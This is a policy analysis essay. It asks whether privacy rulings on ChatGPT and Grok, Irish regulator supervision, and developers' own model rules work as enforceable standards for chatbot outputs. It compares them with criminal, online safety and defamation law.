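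A ruling has to meet four conditions to become a standard for how models behave. It must state what a model must or must not output, and someone must be able to measure whether the model complies. It must also apply to the models that replace the current one, and to other developers. A legal limit on car exhaust meets all four conditions, because it sets a number of grams per kilometre, specifies a test procedure, and applies to next year's cars and to every manufacturer.

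### Testing the three rulings

The Canadian privacy offices recommended that ChatGPT link each personal detail to a source or mark it as unsupported, which was the closest they came to a rule about its answers. An auditor could check this by asking ChatGPT about a few hundred people and counting the details that had neither a source nor a mark. But OpenAI never promised to follow the recommendation. The offices also set no maximum error rate, and PIPEDA's purpose-based standard includes no numerical target.

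Refusing to name public figures' young relatives would be a clear rule about outputs that is easy to check, but OpenAI promised only to test such a refusal.

The findings were also late. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners finished testing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in May 2024, the month OpenAI released GPT-4o. They published their report two years later, when GPT-5.5 was already out, but wrote that the findings may still be relevant to later models if OpenAI develops them in a similar way.

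Some of the legal reasoning will still apply after the test results are out of date. Two provincial authorities concluded that OpenAI had no valid consent for the web text it trained on, and that objection applies to any model trained the same way. But the objection concerns training data, so a developer could satisfy it and still release a chatbot that invents criminal convictions for real people.

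The Grok findings satisfy the first condition much better. Under them, a model must not produce a sexualised deepfake of an identifiable person who has not expressly consented. Compliance can be measured, since the companies agreed to independent audits and quarterly statistics, but there is no pass mark. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada wanted the audits to continue until the companies had "fully resolved" the problem, without defining how many failures that would allow. The audits cover Grok's products rather than one version of the model, so the rule should still apply after an upgrade.

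It is harder to show that other developers follow the Grok findings. Several banned such images before the Office opened its case, so their behaviour matches the ruling but is not a response to it.

The Italian decision meets almost none of the conditions, even leaving aside its annulment in court. The Garante passed the question of false statements to the Irish regulator and fined OpenAI on other grounds. The Garante's 2023 emergency order influenced the company's practice more, but mainly its notices, forms and age checks.

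| Condition | Canada: ChatGPT | Canada: Grok | Italy: ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifies outputs | Barely, in what OpenAI promised | Yes | No |
| Compliance is measurable | Only for recommendations OpenAI did not adopt in full | Yes, but with no pass mark | Yes for notices and forms, not for answers |
| Carries over to later models | The reasoning may, the test results don't | Probably | No, since a court annulled the decision |
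| Other developers follow it | No clear evidence | Many have the same rule, but had it earlier | No clear evidence |

The Amsterdam injunction against Grok is closer to a standard than any of these, because it prohibits a particular output regardless of which model the companies run. But it is preliminary and binds only three companies.

### Before a product is launched

A decision about a finished product will usually come too late to affect its design. The GDPR partly avoids this by giving companies duties that apply before they start processing personal data. If an impact assessment shows that a high risk would remain despite the planned safeguards, Article 36 requires the company to consult the data protection authority before going ahead. The authority normally has eight weeks to give written advice, and it can also use its other powers, including banning the processing.

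The weak point is that the company rates its own risk. A company that rates sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk, as xAI did, has no duty to consult anyone, so an authority that would disagree may discover the problem only after users do.

Authorities can still intervene informally. In June 2023 Google postponed the European launch of Bard, its chatbot at the time, after Ireland's Data Protection Commission said it had not received enough information about privacy. Google launched Bard there a month later with clearer notices and more user controls. The authority achieved this without a formal decision, and far faster than any of the ChatGPT investigations. But the changes did not guarantee that Bard's answers about people would be true.

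Ireland's Data Protection Commission now does much of its work on AI in this way. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Data Protection Commission, 2026) describes supervision as a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, that lets the Commission influence a product's design before the company processes any data. Between 2021 and 2025, the Commission dealt with about 180 AI products and services from companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and X, according to the summary it published in September (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

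A deputy commissioner told a conference in May that AI accounts for a quarter of the authority's contact with companies, and generative AI for 79 per cent of that quarter, according to Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. Generative AI so makes up about a fifth of the total. The authority had 1,222 supervision engagements in 2025, of which 498 concerned multinational technology companies, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*.

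Supervision lets one authority raise the same concern with most of the large developers before they launch anything, but it does much less about what their models output. The Data Protection Commission says it has secured significant improvements on lawful basis, transparency, data minimisation (collecting no more data than necessary) and the protection of children. It does not list accuracy, and the report's chapter of observations on AI has no separate section on it, although complaints about ChatGPT's false statements have been pending in Ireland since at least January 2025.

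Transparency came up in 72 per cent of the supervision decisions (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). Some companies believed they had good reasons to disclose little, for example that fraudsters could evade a detection system if they knew how it worked. Better notices help the people who read them, but they don't change what a chatbot writes about real people.

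Most of the engagements ended in recommendations, which are hard for outsiders to assess because the company and the authority settle them in private. An injured person can't cite an unpublished recommendation, and a small developer can't copy it. The report may help small developers, since the authority also intends it as a guide for companies.

Supervision can work quickly, as a statement on AI agents shows. Agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user, such as reading and answering email. Several companies had planned to train models on what their agents found in users' private messages. The Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), dated 4 December, that these companies, which it did not name, had dropped the plan after talks "in recent weeks". It called such training a serious intrusion on users and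 non-users alike, and incompatible with the GDPR.

This commitment is a precise rule that several developers accepted at once, which did not happen with any of the formal rulings, but it covers only training. If a parent's inbox contains gossip about the teacher, the commitment should keep the gossip out of the next model's weights, but the parent's agent can still read the email and repeat the gossip in a summary. The authority recognised that people who write to an agent's user probably don't know the agent exists, and it is still discussing other issues with the companies.

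Published guidance reaches developers who never deal with the Irish authority. The EDPB's report on ChatGPT, for instance, includes a questionnaire that other companies could use as a checklist, as Mondaq's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* points out. Such a checklist encourages companies to document what they do, but it is less useful for telling an engineer when a model should refuse to answer.

### Developers' own rules about people

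Developers write much more specific rules. OpenAI sets out its rules in its Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its "formal framework for model behavior". Under the 2025 versions, a model should refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if that information is available online. It may give a public official's office phone number but not a personal one. It should be especially careful when a user seems to be compiling a profile of a private individual, and should cite sources for personal information where possible.

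These rules resemble the Canadian recommendations quite closely, but OpenAI published them more than a year before the Canadian offices reported. They also treat information that a user supplies more leniently. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the version released in early 2025 classed sensitive personal data as "restricted" but still let a model transform it if the user had provided it. A user could therefore paste in the teacher's medical letter and ask for a summary. That is sensible for a chatbot, since the user already has the letter, but under the GDPR summarising it is still processing of health data, and the company may need a justification for its own part in that processing.

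OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 that organises the rules around five values, such as minimising harm and being faithful to what people intend. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, so the approach to privacy has probably not changed much. But it is harder to audit whether a model follows a general value than whether it follows a rule about telephone numbers.

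Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, relies even more on judgement. Its January 2026 constitution lists privacy among many values for Claude to weigh, along with access to information and creative expression. Anthropic also wants Claude to acknowledge uncertainty, which should reduce invented biographies if the training works. The constitution's few absolute prohibitions cover generating child sexual abuse material but not sexual images of adults, which Anthropic covers in its usage policy.

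xAI's main published rule is about what users may do. Its acceptable use policy bans "[d]epicting likeness of persons in a pornographic manner" and the sexualisation of children, as quoted by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. xAI also published some instructions for Grok itself. In early January 2026, as Ars Technica reported at the time, these set no restrictions on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes and told Grok to assume that users had good intentions. The ban for users was stricter than the instructions for the model, which helps to explain how so many users could break it.

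| Developer | Private individuals | Public figures | Sexual images | Mention of law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Model Spec (2025 versions) and usage policies | Refuse private or sensitive details, even if they are online | Give generally public facts, but not private contact details | No sexual content involving minors, and no non-consensual intimate content | A general rule to comply with applicable laws |
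| Anthropic: constitution (January 2026) | Weigh privacy against other values | No detailed rule | Absolute ban on child sexual abuse material | The rule of law is one value to weigh, and Claude must not help a business violate its users' privacy illegally |
| xAI: acceptable use policy | Users must not violate anyone's privacy | No detailed rule | No pornographic depictions of real people or sexualisation of children | Users must comply with the law |

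None of the three documents bases its rules about people on data protection law. The law may still have influenced them, since a company's lawyers could have shaped a rule without adding a citation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to safeguarding individuals' privacy and to being open when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour because of local laws. But a reader could not work out from these documents what the GDPR requires of a chatbot, or which rules would change if the law did.

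A published rule also doesn't show how a model behaves. OpenAI says its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). An authority could still use these documents. If a company has promised that its model will refuse to give out private telephone numbers, testers can ask the model for a thousand of them and publish the results.

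### What made xAI act

xAI introduced its main restrictions on 8 and 14 January 2026. By then several governments were already threatening the companies under other laws:

| Date in 2026 | What xAI did | What authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | | India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report on its response |
| 5 January | | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X and set a deadline of 9 January |
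| 8 January | Blocked @Grok from making sexualised deepfakes and limited its image tool to subscribers | The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok |
| 10–11 January | | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok |
| 12 January | | Ofcom opened a formal investigation |
| 14 January | Extended the block to other versions of Grok | California's attorney general opened an investigation |
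| 15 January | | Canada's privacy commissioner opened two complaints |
| 26 January | | The Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act |
| 3 and 16 February | | The British and Irish data protection authorities opened formal cases |

The formal privacy cases can't have caused the restrictions, because they opened afterwards. Data protection may still have contributed, because the ICO had written to the companies in early January and they could expect other authorities to act too. But Ofcom's deadline and the national blocks were more immediate threats. Bad publicity, possible action by app stores and the companies' own concern about child abuse images could also explain the timing, so the dates alone don't establish the cause.

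X promised to block bikini and underwear pictures only where they are illegal, but the Canadian consent rule doesn't depend on whether a picture is a crime. So X was probably thinking mostly about criminal law and online safety law.

The privacy case is more likely to have prompted some later changes. After receiving preliminary findings from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, xAI described further safeguards, including new searches of social media for pictures that broke its rules. The Office noted that these searches were in line with one of its recommendations. The Dutch court case and other investigations were under way in the same months, so the safeguards can't be attributed to the Office alone. It is more clearly responsible for the independent audits and quarterly statistics, which the companies promised directly to it.

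The clearest effect of data protection law on ChatGPT was the objection and deletion form that OpenAI introduced after Italy's emergency order. The improvement in accuracy is harder to attribute to any regulator. Customers want correct answers and competitors also offered chatbots that search the web, so OpenAI would have had good reasons to work on accuracy and web search without a privacy law. Its block on the name of Brian Hood, the Australian mayor, seems to have followed his threat to sue for defamation.

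### What the other laws cover

Most of these laws cover part of the same problem but leave different gaps. Data protection law usually exempts someone who makes a deepfake at home for their own use, but criminal law can punish them. In England and Wales, the new offence of creating such images came into force in February 2026. Police still have to identify the person who made the image, and a prosecution doesn't make the company change its model.

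The US has no general federal data protection law, so Americans depend more on specific statutes. The Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without consent, including realistic fakes. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The person depicted can use this procedure without proving who made the picture or whether X is a controller. But the procedure applies only after publication, and it doesn't cover ordinary bikini pictures or false text. It also doesn't require a developer to stop its model from producing another image.

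Online safety laws require platforms to manage risks across the whole service. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, compared with 4 per cent under data protection law, and can ask a court to block a service. But in February 2026 Ofcom said it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service, because of how the UK's Online Safety Act applied to chatbots. The ICO could investigate, since data protection law applies whether or not users share what they make. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar weakness, because its strictest duties apply only to designated services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

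Defamation law addresses false statements most directly, but claims can be hard to win. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT generated a response to a journalist stating that Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun rights organisation. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for the company. The journalist had been warned that ChatGPT could be wrong, quickly established that the claim was false and never published it. The court also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered damage.

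Under the GDPR, Walters could have complained about the statement's accuracy or asked for a correction without showing that anyone believed it or that it had harmed him. The European taskforce on ChatGPT also gave warnings less weight than the Georgia court did. But a successful defamation claimant can win substantial damages, and in many countries associations can sue for defamation, as Campact did in Germany, while data protection law doesn't protect them.

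| Law | What it adds to data protection law | What it leaves to data protection law |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal laws on intimate images | Punishes users who act privately | The design of the tool, and false text |
| US Take It Down Act | Removal within 48 hours | Images before publication, and training data |
| UK Online Safety Act and EU Digital Services Act | Duties to reduce risks across a platform, and higher fines | Many private uses of chatbots, and rights of access and correction |
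| EU ban on undressing tools | Bans the tool itself, with no need to decide who is a controller | Most bikini pictures, and all text |
| Defamation law | Damages for harm to reputation, sometimes also for organisations | Errors that do no provable harm, and true but private facts |

### A floor, or changes already made

Supporters of the privacy rulings can argue that the rulings set a minimum standard that will outlast the publicity. Before June 2026, no Canadian authority had rejected a company's argument that users alone were responsible for deepfakes made with its image generator. Any company that releases such a tool in Canada now knows what the federal office expects. The Amsterdam injunction suggests that courts can turn similar reasoning into an enforceable order.

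The opposing view is that the rulings mostly approve what companies have already done. OpenAI had retired the models at issue and introduced its most useful measures before the Canadian offices reported, and xAI had restricted Grok before those offices opened their case. xAI's own policy also already banned pornographic pictures of real people. On this view, privacy rulings document in detail a problem that other pressures have partly solved.

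For sexualised images, the first view seems stronger than the dates suggest. xAI had the right rule in December 2025 but did not make its software follow it. The Canadian findings add an outside check on whether the software follows the rule, which matters most once journalists have stopped counting the images. The check is still weak, because the federal office can't impose a penalty if xAI fails an audit.

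The three rulings set almost no minimum standard for false statements. No authority has fixed an acceptable error rate, required a chatbot to withhold accusations it can't source, or tested a current model's answers about private individuals. A developer that released a less accurate chatbot would find no limit in the rulings on how often the chatbot could falsely accuse people of crimes.
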